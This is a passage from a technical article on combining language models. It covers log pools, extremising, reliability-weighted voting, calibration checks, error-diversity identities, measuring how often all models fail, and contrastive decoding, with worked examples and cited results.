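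The calculation is easy to apply to language models. The true distribution is unknown, but only the difference between E₁ and E₂ matters, and that equals the difference in the models' average log loss on fresh text. (Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to what came next.) D can be computed without labels.

Heskes had in mind neural networks of one type trained on different resamples of the same data, and warned about overfitting. The best solution often gives many models a weight of exactly zero, and small errors in the estimates can change which models those are. Heskes proposed perturbing the error estimates about 20 times, by amounts that reflect their uncertainty, solving for the weights each time and averaging the results.

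Weights can also change over time or from token to token. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* describes a method that updates log-pool weights as outcomes arrive. If the members are calibrated, the method does nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DLLG*, trained a small network to set each model's weight at every token, using about 24,000 training examples and records of which models had answered each one correctly. With three models of half a billion parameters each, this approach averaged 33.8% over seven tests, against 32.9% for the best rival method and 31.4% for the best single model.

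Those weights don't have to sum to 1. Training moves each model's weight towards the chance that the model is right, regardless of the other models' weights. When three similar models are all likely to be right, the total approaches 3 and the combination is much too confident. This overconfidence doesn't change the top token, but it makes the probabilities a poor guide to reliability.

### Choosing the total

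Forecasting researchers, by contrast, usually began with a plain average of people's probabilities and found it too cautious. If many forecasters with different information all say 60%, someone who knew everything they knew could be much more confident. Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast away from the base rate.

*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) averages the forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the result by one number fitted to past data. For yes-or-no questions, this is a log pool whose weights sum to that number. The model assumes that each forecaster's log-odds are the right log-odds shrunk toward zero, plus individual noise. In a test with more than 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical events, the method beat several widely used alternatives.

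Correcting each forecaster's probabilities before pooling them may help. Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, compared several ways of ordering the two steps. Among the simpler methods, the best recalibrated each forecaster first and then averaged the log-odds. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 26.7% better than that of a plain average.

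An extremising factor fitted to a diverse crowd can be far too large for a group whose members share the same information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) notes that teams of "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records, often need little or no extremising because each member already uses most of the available information. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that shared information can even make it right to move the average towards the base rate. They also warn that models often pick up similar features from their training data. Applying an extremising factor from human forecasting to language models unchanged would therefore be a mistake.

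Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, ask which factor is safest when nobody knows how much the forecasters' information overlaps. In one of their examples, a coin's bias is unknown, with every value equally likely, and two forecasters each see one flip. A forecaster who sees heads should give the next flip a 2/3 probability of heads. If both see heads, the correct probability is 3/4. Averaging their forecasts gives 2/3, which is too low. Multiplying them and renormalizing gives 4/5, which is too high because both flips depend on the same unknown bias and so are not independent given the next flip.

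Their rule multiplies the distance between the average forecast and the prior by a constant. The safest constant is about 1.29 for two forecasters and approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows. If two models both give 80% and the prior is 50%, the rule gives 89%. They measure success as a share of how much someone with all the evidence could improve on the prior. With two forecasters, the plain average guarantees 71% of that improvement and their rule guarantees 76%. With five, the guarantees are 34% and 41%.

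These guarantees assume that the forecasters report correct expectations given their own evidence, that the prior is known, that error is measured as squared error, and that each new piece of evidence is worth less the more one already knows. The last assumption fails if, for example, two forecasters each see one of two coin flips and must predict whether the flips match. Each can only answer 50%, and no pooling rule can recover the answer from those two forecasts, although together the forecasters know it. The rule is also meant for quantities such as economic growth, not probabilities. With a factor of 1.73, it would turn an average probability of 80% into 102%.

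The best factor ranges from 1, when all k forecasters have the same signal, to k, when they have independent signals that add up to the answer. This range is more informative than the recommended factor. Anyone with past results should therefore fit the factor to them.

### Weighted votes

The same reasoning applies when models give only answers. Suppose a model is right with probability p on yes-or-no questions. Its vote for "yes" is p/(1−p) times as likely when "yes" is true as when it is false. If the models' errors are independent, we can multiply these ratios, or equivalently add up their logarithms. Each vote therefore has a weight of

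log( p / (1−p) )

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that the best rule for independent voters choosing between two options is to weight each vote by log(p/(1−p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. With accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The best model therefore outvotes the other two combined, and the group is right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple majority. A model that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and a worse one gets a negative weight because its vote for "yes" is evidence for "no". With m wrong options, the weight becomes log(m × p/(1−p)), which is zero for a model that guesses at random.

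These are full weights, so they count shared evidence repeatedly, as a product of experts does. For example, three copies of a model get three times the weight of one copy.

### Estimating reliability without labels

The rule needs each model's accuracy, which normally requires questions with known answers. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, estimate it from the pattern of agreement between models, using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979:

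1. Assume that every model has the same reliability, for instance 60%.
2. For each question, use the reliabilities to compute how likely each proposed answer is to be correct.
3. Set each model's reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Judging a model's reliability by how often it agrees with other models works when their errors are independent. Models that make unrelated mistakes rarely choose the same wrong answer, so one that often agrees with the others is probably right. When models share errors, this method can make a common misconception look like reliability.

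Rozza and colleagues tested nine models of up to 3 billion parameters on 1,560 questions, mostly multiple choice. They sampled each model eight times per question. To score an answer, they multiplied the share of each model's samples that gave that answer by the model's log-odds weight, then added the results across models.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 63.0% |
| Average of the models' answer distributions, equal weights | 71.4% |
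| Best single model | 75.0% |
| Log-odds weights from labelled questions | 76.2% |
| Log-odds weights estimated without labels | 76.9% |

Weights estimated without labels did as well as weights based on known answers, since the 0.6-point difference is within the uncertainty once the analysis allows for refitting. The combination's gain over the best single model is small and comes mostly from GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, where it was 20 points ahead. On the two largest tests, it was level with that model. Using whichever model was best on each test would have scored 76.3%. The combination runs 22 billion parameters per question on average, compared with 3 billion for the best single model.

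When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than independent errors would predict. Rozza and colleagues therefore added a "lure" to their method, a wrong answer that several models could choose at once, with a separate susceptibility for each model. With one answer per model, this changed almost nothing. With eight samples per model, it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points when models with a common origin shared a lure, and by 0.4 points when all nine models shared one.

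This is evidence against elaborate corrections, at least when there are no labels to fit them. It is hard to tell from unlabelled answers alone whether many models agree on an answer because it is right or because they make the same mistake. A correction also improves accuracy only if it changes the top answer, and discounting every model equally doesn't change the order of the answers.

The shared errors still inflate the method's confidence. On average it gave its chosen answer a probability of 99.1%, but it was right 76.9% of the time. Part of this overconfidence comes from counting eight samples from one model as eight independent pieces of evidence. When Rozza and colleagues counted them as one, average confidence fell to 91.7% and accuracy hardly changed. But with this discount, in 58 of the 84 possible groups of three models, the estimation settled on a solution in which every model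 was usually wrong, and average accuracy in those groups fell to 16%. It seems safer to estimate the weights first and correct the confidence afterwards.

### Checking calibration after pooling

Calibrated members don't guarantee a calibrated pool. A plain average of calibrated forecasts tends to be underconfident, and a product of models with overlapping evidence is overconfident. The check needs labelled questions that played no part in choosing the weights:

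1. Record the pool's top answer and its probability for each question.
2. Group the questions by that probability, for instance 50–60%, 60–70% and so on.
3. In each group, compare the average probability with the share of correct answers.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. It was 0.22 for Rozza and colleagues' method. A few hundred questions are enough to detect serious double counting. Among 100 answers given with 94% confidence, a calibrated pool makes about 6 errors, give or take 2 or 3. Chance can't plausibly explain 20 errors, as in the example with a single shared source.

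The simplest fix is to apply a temperature to the pooled probabilities, choosing the one that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled questions. In the two-model example, the best temperature is 2, which halves the total weight and brings the pooled probability from 94% back to 80%. Fitting only one number carries little risk of overfitting, but the result should still be checked on a second set of labelled questions.

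The fitted total also gives a rough estimate of the overlap. If five calibrated models start with full weights and the best total is 1.67 instead of 5, the formula for Gaussian evidence implies a correlation of about 0.5.

The questions on which all the models agree need a separate check, because shared errors are concentrated there and the pool is most confident there. An acceptable average across all questions can hide a problem with these. For longer texts, the check should use the probability of the whole answer, since small errors in next-token probabilities can add up over hundreds of tokens.

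## Checking that the models make different mistakes

Averaging or multiplying the models' distributions can't remove a mistake that every model makes. Before combining models, it therefore helps to know how much their differences would improve the result and how often they all fail on the same input.

### What disagreement is worth

When models predict a number, an exact formula gives the benefit of averaging. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks:

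squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − ambiguity

The ambiguity is the average squared difference between the members' predictions and their mean. To derive the formula, we split each member's error into the member's difference from the mean and the error of the mean. Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term vanishes when we average over the members, because differences from a mean add up to zero.

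The three watches from the background section are off by +2, −3 and 0 minutes. Their average squared error is 4.33 and their ambiguity is 4.22, so averaging the watches leaves a squared error of 0.11, the square of a third of a minute. After the clocks go forward, the errors become −58, −63 and −60 minutes. The ambiguity is still 4.22, but the average squared error is now 3,644, so averaging the watches leaves a squared error of 3,640.

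Since the left side of the formula can't be negative, the members' average squared error is always at least as large as the ambiguity. Strong disagreement therefore proves that some members are badly wrong, but members that agree may be right or wrong. Computing the ambiguity doesn't require the right answers, so Krogh and Vedelsby used it to choose which examples to label. They trained five small networks to approximate a simple curve, and at each step added whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed about most. These networks had clearly lower error than networks trained on randomly chosen examples. Choosing test questions this way would make a test set unreliable, because it would pass over the questions on which every model makes the same mistake.

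### The same identity for distributions

The log pool has a matching identity, which Heskes used to set weights. Let t be the true distribution, wᵢ be non-negative weights that sum to 1, and Z be the total of the weighted products before rescaling.

1. Taking the logarithm of the pool gives log pool(x) = Σ wᵢ log pᵢ(x) − log Z.
2. Subtract both sides from log t(x) and average over x drawn from t. Because the weights sum to 1, the result is KL(t‖pool) = Σ wᵢ KL(t‖pᵢ) + log Z.
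3. This holds for any distribution t, including the pool itself. In that case the left side is zero, so −log Z = Σ wᵢ KL(pool‖pᵢ).
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives the identity:

KL(truth‖pool) = Σ wᵢ KL(truth‖memberᵢ) − Σ wᵢ KL(pool‖memberᵢ)

This is why the pool is never worse than the weighted average of its members. By step 3, the last term equals −log Z, where Z is the total that rescaling normally discards. Anyone running a log pool can therefore use Z to measure how much the members' disagreement helps at every token, without labels.

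The question about Australia's capital shows how useful the guarantee is. The right answer is certain, so each model's error is its log loss on "Canberra". Models E, A and B are the same as before, and a new model F gives "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne" the probabilities (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). Each weight is one half, and small discrepancies are due to rounding.

| Pair | Members' log losses | Average | Disagreement term | Log pool's log loss |
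|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and A | 0.92 and 1.61 | 1.26 | 0.03 | 1.24 |
| E and B | 0.92 and 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| E and F | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

Every pool beats the average of its members, but only the pool of E and F beats its better member. E and A both favour "Sydney", so pooling them gains little. E and B disagree the most, but B alone does better than their pool because it was already nearly right. E and F are equally good, but E errs towards "Sydney" and F towards "Melbourne". Their pool gives "Canberra" 47% and ranks it first, although neither member did.

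The guarantee fails if the weights sum to more than 1. Multiplying E and A at full weight gives "Canberra" a probability of 18%, for a log loss of 1.70, which is worse than either member's.

As Heskes notes, the linear pool is also never worse than its average member. But its gain depends on the probabilities the members give to the right answer, so measuring that gain requires labels.

### Bias, variance and diversity

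Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend these identities to a broad range of error measures. Leaving aside noise in the labels, they prove that

expected error = average bias + average variance − diversity

Bias is the error that would remain if we trained a model many times on fresh data and averaged the predictions. Variance measures how much the model changes from one training run to the next. Diversity is the disagreement term from the identities above, averaged over training runs.

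Diversity has a minus sign in the formula, but increasing it lowers the error only if bias and variance stay the same. In one test on handwritten digits, Wood and colleagues compared ensembles of small networks with ensembles of networks five times as wide. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the ensemble of larger networks had a lower error because its bias and variance were so much lower. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that training strong networks to disagree can also make an ensemble worse.

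The decomposition also shows that combining models of the same family can only cancel variance, because they share the same bias. Mixing families can reduce bias too, since different families may have different biases. For language models, this favours mixing families over drawing more answers from one model, provided that the families' biases do differ.

For votes, where each answer is either right or wrong, Wood and colleagues prove that the effect of diversity always depends on the correct answers, whatever the combining rule. Diversity can also make the result worse. If three independent voters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. Nobody can therefore tell from the voters' answers alone whether a vote will help.

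### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

People often check a group of models by averaging the correlation between errors over all pairs of models. This average leaves out some information, as shown by an example with three models that are each wrong half the time.

In the first case, the number of wrong models is always even. Four patterns are equally likely: all three models are right, or exactly one is right, which can be any of the three. In the second case, the number of wrong models is always odd, and the four equally likely patterns are that all three are wrong or that any one of them is the only one wrong.

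| | Always even | Always odd | Fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A given model is wrong | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A given pair is wrong together | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| All three are wrong | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| The majority is right | 25% | 75% | 50% |

In every column, any two models are both wrong exactly as often as independence predicts, so each pairwise correlation is zero. The effective number of votes is always 3, yet the majority's accuracy ranges from 25% to 75%.

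The table also shows that the all-wrong rate doesn't determine how often a vote succeeds. In the even case, at least one model is always right, but usually the other two are wrong and outvote it. A method that always picked a correct model when there was one would score 100%, while the vote scores 25%. In the odd case, that method would do no better than the vote.

A less artificial example has the same problem. Suppose every model gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and on the rest each model errs independently 20% of the time. Each model is then wrong on 24% of questions, and any two have an error correlation of only 0.17. By the formula for effective votes, ten such models are equivalent to four independent ones. Four independent models with that error rate would all be wrong on 0.3% of questions. The ten models are all wrong on 5%, and adding more models can't bring that rate below 5%.

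### How often every model fails

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this rate across 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The all-wrong rate sets a ceiling on any method that returns one of the members' own answers:

accuracy ≤ 1 − all-wrong rate

The ceiling applies to votes, routers (which pick a model for each question), and cascades (which try a cheap model first and pass hard questions to a stronger one). It doesn't apply to pooled distributions or to another model that writes a new answer from the members' drafts. For example, the pool of E and F ranks "Canberra" first even though both members' top answers are wrong.

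The room for gain is the ceiling minus the best model's accuracy, which equals the share of questions that the best model gets wrong and at least one other model gets right. The table uses Chen's figures and gives the room for gain in percentage points. The easy mix combines four standard tests, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Models | Questions | All wrong | Best model | Room for gain |
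|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy mix | 15 | 480 | 3.3% | 92.3% | 4.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 200 | 3.0% | 85.0% | 12.0 |
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 5.2% | 83.6% | 11.2 |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 7.9% | 82.5% | 9.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0% | 84.6% | 15.4 |

Chen compared the share of MATH-500 competition maths problems that all 67 models got wrong, 5.2%, with the share predicted from pairwise correlations. The prediction assumes that a hidden score determines whether each model gets a question right, and that the scores of all the models jointly follow a bell curve. It gives 2.1% with one average correlation for all pairs and 2.3% with a separate correlation for each pair. The ratio of the observed rate to the predicted rate grows with the number of models, from 1 for a pair to about 2.5 for all 67, as it would if some questions led every model to a wrong answer.

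The size of the gap is uncertain because the 5.2% rests on only 17 questions. Its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the true rate could be close to the prediction or nearly four times as high. An earlier version of Chen's analysis reported a 32-fold gap because it used the correlation between right-or-wrong marks (0.53). The method needs the correlation between the hidden scores (0.78), called the tetrachoric correlation.

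Limits on answer length or failures to recognise correct answers may also explain some of the 17 questions. The best of the 67 current models scored 83.6%, which is low given that developers had reported scores above 95% on MATH-500 by early 2025. Chen found one such grading failure elsewhere, in which the original grader misread long answers and marked one model 26 points too low. Chen then regraded everything.

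Question format also affects how often all the models fail together. Chen found no question on multiple-choice GPQA-Diamond that every model got wrong, but when the models answered 79 of the same questions without seeing the options, they all failed on 10 (12.7%). Luck explains part of this difference. If 52 models knew nothing about a four-option question and guessed independently, the chance that all of them would miss it would be less than one in a million. Some of the 15.4 points of room on the multiple-choice test therefore probably come from lucky guesses, which no method could identify in advance.

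### Room for gain is hard to use

On the easy mix, Chen tried four routers. A simple one, which learned from the wording of earlier questions, scored 90.6% on new questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model. Two more powerful learned routers did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, was given each question and a short description of every model's strengths, and it chose the best overall model every time. A question's wording apparently helps little in predicting which model will be right when strong models disagree. But the easy mix has only 4.4 points of room for improvement, and Chen trained no routers on the harder tests, where there is more to gain.

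Chen formed all 455 groups of three from the 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 2 points less accurate on the easy mix and 10 points less on MMLU-Pro. When members differ widely in quality, two weak models can outvote a strong one.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found the same with a larger group in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access and took the majority answer.

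| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

The vote beat the average model by almost ten points but lost to the best one by six. Manrique and colleagues attribute the loss to shared errors, since models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. They conclude that the group "knows" the answer but that no method can recover it without labels.

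That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Manrique and colleagues tested only a vote with equal weights, in which eleven models scoring 80% or less could outvote the four that scored above 85%. Weights based on reliability might have done better, as they did by a small margin in tests by Rozza and colleagues, even without labels. The 98.4% is also less impressive than it looks, because if all 15 models had guessed at random among the four options, at least one would have been right 98.7% of the time.

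All 15 models got five questions wrong. One depended on a document that the models never received, another was ambiguous, a third was about a point legal scholars dispute, and the other two had "both" or "none" as the correct option. A high all-wrong rate can therefore reflect bad questions as well as weaknesses the models share.

### More answers from one model, or more models

One can draw several answers from the best model instead of mixing models. Chen compared the two approaches on MMLU-Pro, using six models of similar accuracy for the mixed groups. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 between answers from different models. Three answers from the best model are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes, and three from different models to about 1.6. With three answers each, the mixed groups were more accurate in all 60 random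 splits of the data, by 2.7 points on average. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied the same choice on questions that call for rough estimates of quantities. Numerical errors can cancel, so averaging should be more likely to help here than voting. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, and measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100,000 is off by 2.

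Each model answered each question about 350 times, so Fortuna and Bertalanič could separate its average error on the question, which all its answers share, from the scatter of individual answers around that average. For a typical model, the shared error made up 91% of the error variance, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging 30 answers reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the model's errors had been equally likely to fall above or below the truth on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

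Answers from different models had an error correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them would be worth 1.65 independent answers. A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than the average for teams of answers from just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 possible mixtures was significantly better than a team of answers from the most accurate model. A mixture's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were on average and hardly at all on how strongly their errors correlated.

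All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and ten had an overall bias that chance couldn't explain. The estimated biases were all upwards, so mixing models didn't cancel them. The models' errors on individual questions remained similar even after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend towards middling values. Faulty answer keys don't seem to be the main cause, since removing the suspect 5.5% of questions changed little.

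Two further experiments show that the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1 made the answers of four models about four times as scattered, but changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. When groups of five copies of a model discussed their answers, the scatter shrank by 93%, but their shared error stayed the same. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that the members are right.

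Fortuna and Bertalanič switched off extended reasoning and tested no leading commercial models. Averaging a model's answers can help more when they vary more from one attempt to the next. On 15 questions about counting objects in containers, averaging reduced one model's error by 22%.

### Which models make similar mistakes

The result of a vote depends on whether the models give the same wrong answer, as well as on how often they fail together. Suppose two of five models are right and three are wrong. The right answer wins with two votes if the three wrong answers are all different, but loses three to two if they are the same.

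*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions).

| | Average agreement when both are wrong | If wrong answers were random |
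|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

On the HuggingFace leaderboard, agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same developer and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers. On HELM, agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in a concurrent study.

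Public information about how developers built their models is a poor substitute for testing whether the models make different mistakes. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

However, the random baseline is too low for a fair comparison. Question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, so even unrelated models would agree more often than random guessers. The effect of accuracy may also come partly from the questions. The few that a very accurate model gets wrong are more likely to contain a trap or have a faulty answer key, and either would lead other accurate models to the same option. The shared wrong answer wins a vote whatever the cause, but the cause affects whether choosing different models would help.

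The baseline matters even more for probability forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three models work like "a single oracle with noise". The correlation hardly changed after Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

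That measure produces high correlations even for unrelated forecasts, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters each independently pick a probability at random between 0 and 1, and half the questions resolve as yes. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.75. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not enough to show that the models tend to make the same mistakes. Computing the correlation separately for questions that resolved as yes and as no would remove the effect.

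Spiro does have better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points, so averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of 11 points.

### Measuring the room for gain

Anyone considering a vote, a router or a cascade can find out in advance how much it could gain at most, using a single set of graded questions:

1. Collect a few hundred questions of the kind the system will face, in the same format. If users will ask open questions, don't test with multiple choice. Leave out any questions used to set weights.
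2. Run every candidate model on every question and grade the answers. Record the results in a table with one row per question and one column per model. Read some of the answers marked wrong to check the grading.
3. Count the rows in which every model is wrong. Read each of these questions and drop any that are faulty. The remaining share is the all-wrong rate.
4. Find the accuracy of the best model. Picking the best model and measuring it on the same questions flatters it slightly, so use one half of the questions to choose it and the other half to measure it.
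5. Subtract both figures from 100%. The result is the room for gain.
6. Apply the planned vote to the table. Count the questions on which it corrects the best model and those on which it overrules a right answer.

For MATH-500, step 5 gives a maximum of 100 − 5.2 − 83.6 = 11.2 points. To allow for chance, Chen replaces the all-wrong rate with the lower end of its confidence interval, 3.0%, which raises the maximum to 13.4 points. If no row is all wrong, the true all-wrong rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of questions, or 1% for 300 questions.

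If even the higher figure is too small to justify the cost of running several models, a vote, router or cascade is not worth building. If the room for improvement is large but the vote in step 6 loses more questions than it gains, the designer needs a way to tell which model is right. For code, running tests may be enough. Otherwise, the designer can try unequal weights or drop the weakest models, then check the new rule on fresh questions.

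The ceiling doesn't apply to log pools. A planned log pool's expected log loss is the members' weighted average log loss minus the disagreement term, according to the identity for log pools. If that is higher than the best member's log loss on the same text, the best member alone assigns better probabilities.

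## Subtracting a weaker model: the method and the condition for a gain

A log pool with non-negative weights is never worse than the weighted average of its members. A negative weight removes this guarantee, so whether subtraction helps depends on how the two models' errors are related.

### The method

For each new token, contrastive decoding works as follows:

1. Run the expert and the amateur on the same preceding text.
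2. Find the expert's highest probability for any token, and drop every token with less than α times that probability. This rule is the plausibility mask. Li and colleagues used α = 0.1.
3. Score each remaining token by the expert's log-probability minus the amateur's.
4. Choose the token with the highest score, or turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function and draw a token.

The score in step 3 is the original one. It depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a token can win with a low probability from the expert if the amateur gives it a much lower one. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the version with contrast strength λ instead, (1+λ) × expert logit − λ × amateur logit. In terms of probabilities, this is

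contrast p(x) ∝ E(x) × ( E(x) / A(x) )^λ

where E(x) and A(x) are the probabilities that the expert and the amateur give to token x. The formula starts from the expert's probability and adjusts it by the ratio. At λ = 0 the amateur has no effect. O'Brien and Lewis used λ = 0.5 in most of their experiments. They also applied the mask directly to the logits, where α = 0.1 means keeping every token whose logit is within 2.3 of the highest. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, compared the two scores on school maths problems and found that results with the λ version depended less on the exact settings.

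### Why there is a mask

Li and colleagues added the mask to prevent two kinds of failure. In their first example, the expert gives the correct next token, "1961", a probability of 0.1. It gives the nonsense token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the amateur gives that token 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The expert's probability for "NetMessage" is almost 40,000 times the amateur's, so "NetMessage" gets the highest score. The mask removes it because its probability is far below a tenth of the expert's top probability.

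The second failure affects easy tokens. The tokeniser splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Its score, the difference in log-probability, is therefore only 0.0006, and many bad continuations score higher. The mask leaves only "orn", because all the other tokens together have a probability of about 0.01.

A moderate λ reduces both problems. At λ = 0.5, the formula multiplies the probability of "NetMessage" by about 194, the square root of the ratio, which leaves it below one in a million. For another token to score higher than "orn", the expert would have to give it nearly 10,000 times the amateur's probability. But at λ = 2, "NetMessage" would score higher than any token to which both models give the same probability.

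The mask also limits what subtraction can correct. If the expert gives one token more than 1/(1+α) of the probability, no other token can pass the mask. With α = 0.1, the limit is 91%. An expert that gives a wrong token 95% probability will therefore produce it whatever the amateur's distribution is. When the mask leaves a single token, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) identifies as a source of misleading improvements.

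### The Australian example

In the question about Australia's capital, let model E be the expert and model A the amateur. With λ = 0.5, the formula multiplies each of the expert's probabilities by the square root of the ratio.

| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Amateur | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Expert ÷ amateur | 0.71 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Expert × √ratio | 0.423 | 0.566 | 0.100 |
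| Contrast, rescaled | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The top answer changes from "Sydney" to "Canberra", which corrects the expert's error. The same change happens at any λ above about 0.22. All three cities pass the mask, since the threshold is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

But the calculation doesn't use the fact that Canberra is the capital. If the two models gave these same probabilities on a question where the first option was right, subtraction would change a right answer into a wrong one. Subtraction promotes the tokens that the expert favours more than the amateur does, which helps only if those tokens tend to be right.

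### The exact condition

Let t be the true distribution of the next token. The first half of the derivation for log pools needs only weights that sum to 1, so it also holds for the weights 1+λ and −λ:

KL(t‖contrast) = (1+λ) KL(t‖E) − λ KL(t‖A) + log Z

Here Z = Σ E(x)^(1+λ) × A(x)^(−λ) is the total before rescaling. The last term is a known quantity. The Rényi divergence of order 1+λ, a relative of the KL divergence, is D(E‖A) = (1/λ) log Z. Substituting this and rearranging gives

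fall in log loss = λ × [ KL(t‖A) − KL(t‖E) − D(E‖A) ]

Subtraction therefore lowers the log loss only if the amateur's error exceeds the expert's by more than the Rényi divergence between them. In the example, this divergence, D(E‖A), is 0.17 at λ = 0.5, and whether subtraction helps depends on which city is right.

| If the right answer is | KL(t‖A) − KL(t‖E) | D(E‖A) | Change in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
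| Canberra | 0.69 | 0.17 | −0.26 |
| Melbourne | 0.00 | 0.17 | +0.08 |
| Sydney | −0.34 | 0.17 | +0.25 |

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) states the identity behind this condition for any order and traces it to earlier work by Csiszár. In an ordinary log pool, log Z is zero or negative, so disagreement between the models lowers the loss. If one weight is negative, log Z is zero or positive, so disagreement raises the loss. A log pool gets its benefit whatever the truth is, whereas subtraction helps only if the amateur's errors make up for this increase.

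Subtraction always worsens the log loss of an expert whose probabilities are exactly right, unless the two models are identical. When the expert is exactly right, KL(t‖E) is zero and KL(t‖A) equals KL(E‖A). Van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence equals the KL divergence at order 1 and never decreases as its order rises, so the harm from subtraction is at least as large as the benefit.

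As λ approaches 0, the condition for a gain becomes

Σ ( t(x) − E(x) ) × log( E(x) / A(x) ) > 0

The first factor is positive for tokens that are right more often than the expert's probability implies. The second is positive for tokens to which the expert assigns a higher probability than the amateur does. For a gain, the two factors must, on balance, have the same sign.

The condition also explains why too much subtraction hurts. Suppose the two models give the example's probabilities on many questions, and the first option is right 40% of the time, the second 50% and the third 10%. The expert gave the second option only 40%, so some subtraction helps. The difference between the models' errors is 0.21 at every λ, but the Rényi divergence rises from 0.11 near λ = 0 to 0.17 at λ = 0.5 and 0.23 at λ = 1. The log loss is lowest at λ ≈ 0.43, and beyond λ ≈ 0.86 it is higher than the expert's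 own. O'Brien and Lewis saw a similar rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, where their largest model scored 51.0% alone, 57.7% at λ = 0.25 and 44.6% at λ = 1.

When a mask removes some tokens, the condition applies to the remaining tokens, with each model's probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 over them. If the mask removes the correct token, the log loss is infinite, so log losses should be compared without the mask.

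### Measuring the condition for pairs of tokens

Greedy decoding depends only on which token comes first, so a simpler condition applies. For a right token and a wrong one, subtraction changes the log-odds of the right token by

λ × [ (expert logit − amateur logit for the right token) − (the same difference for the wrong token) ]

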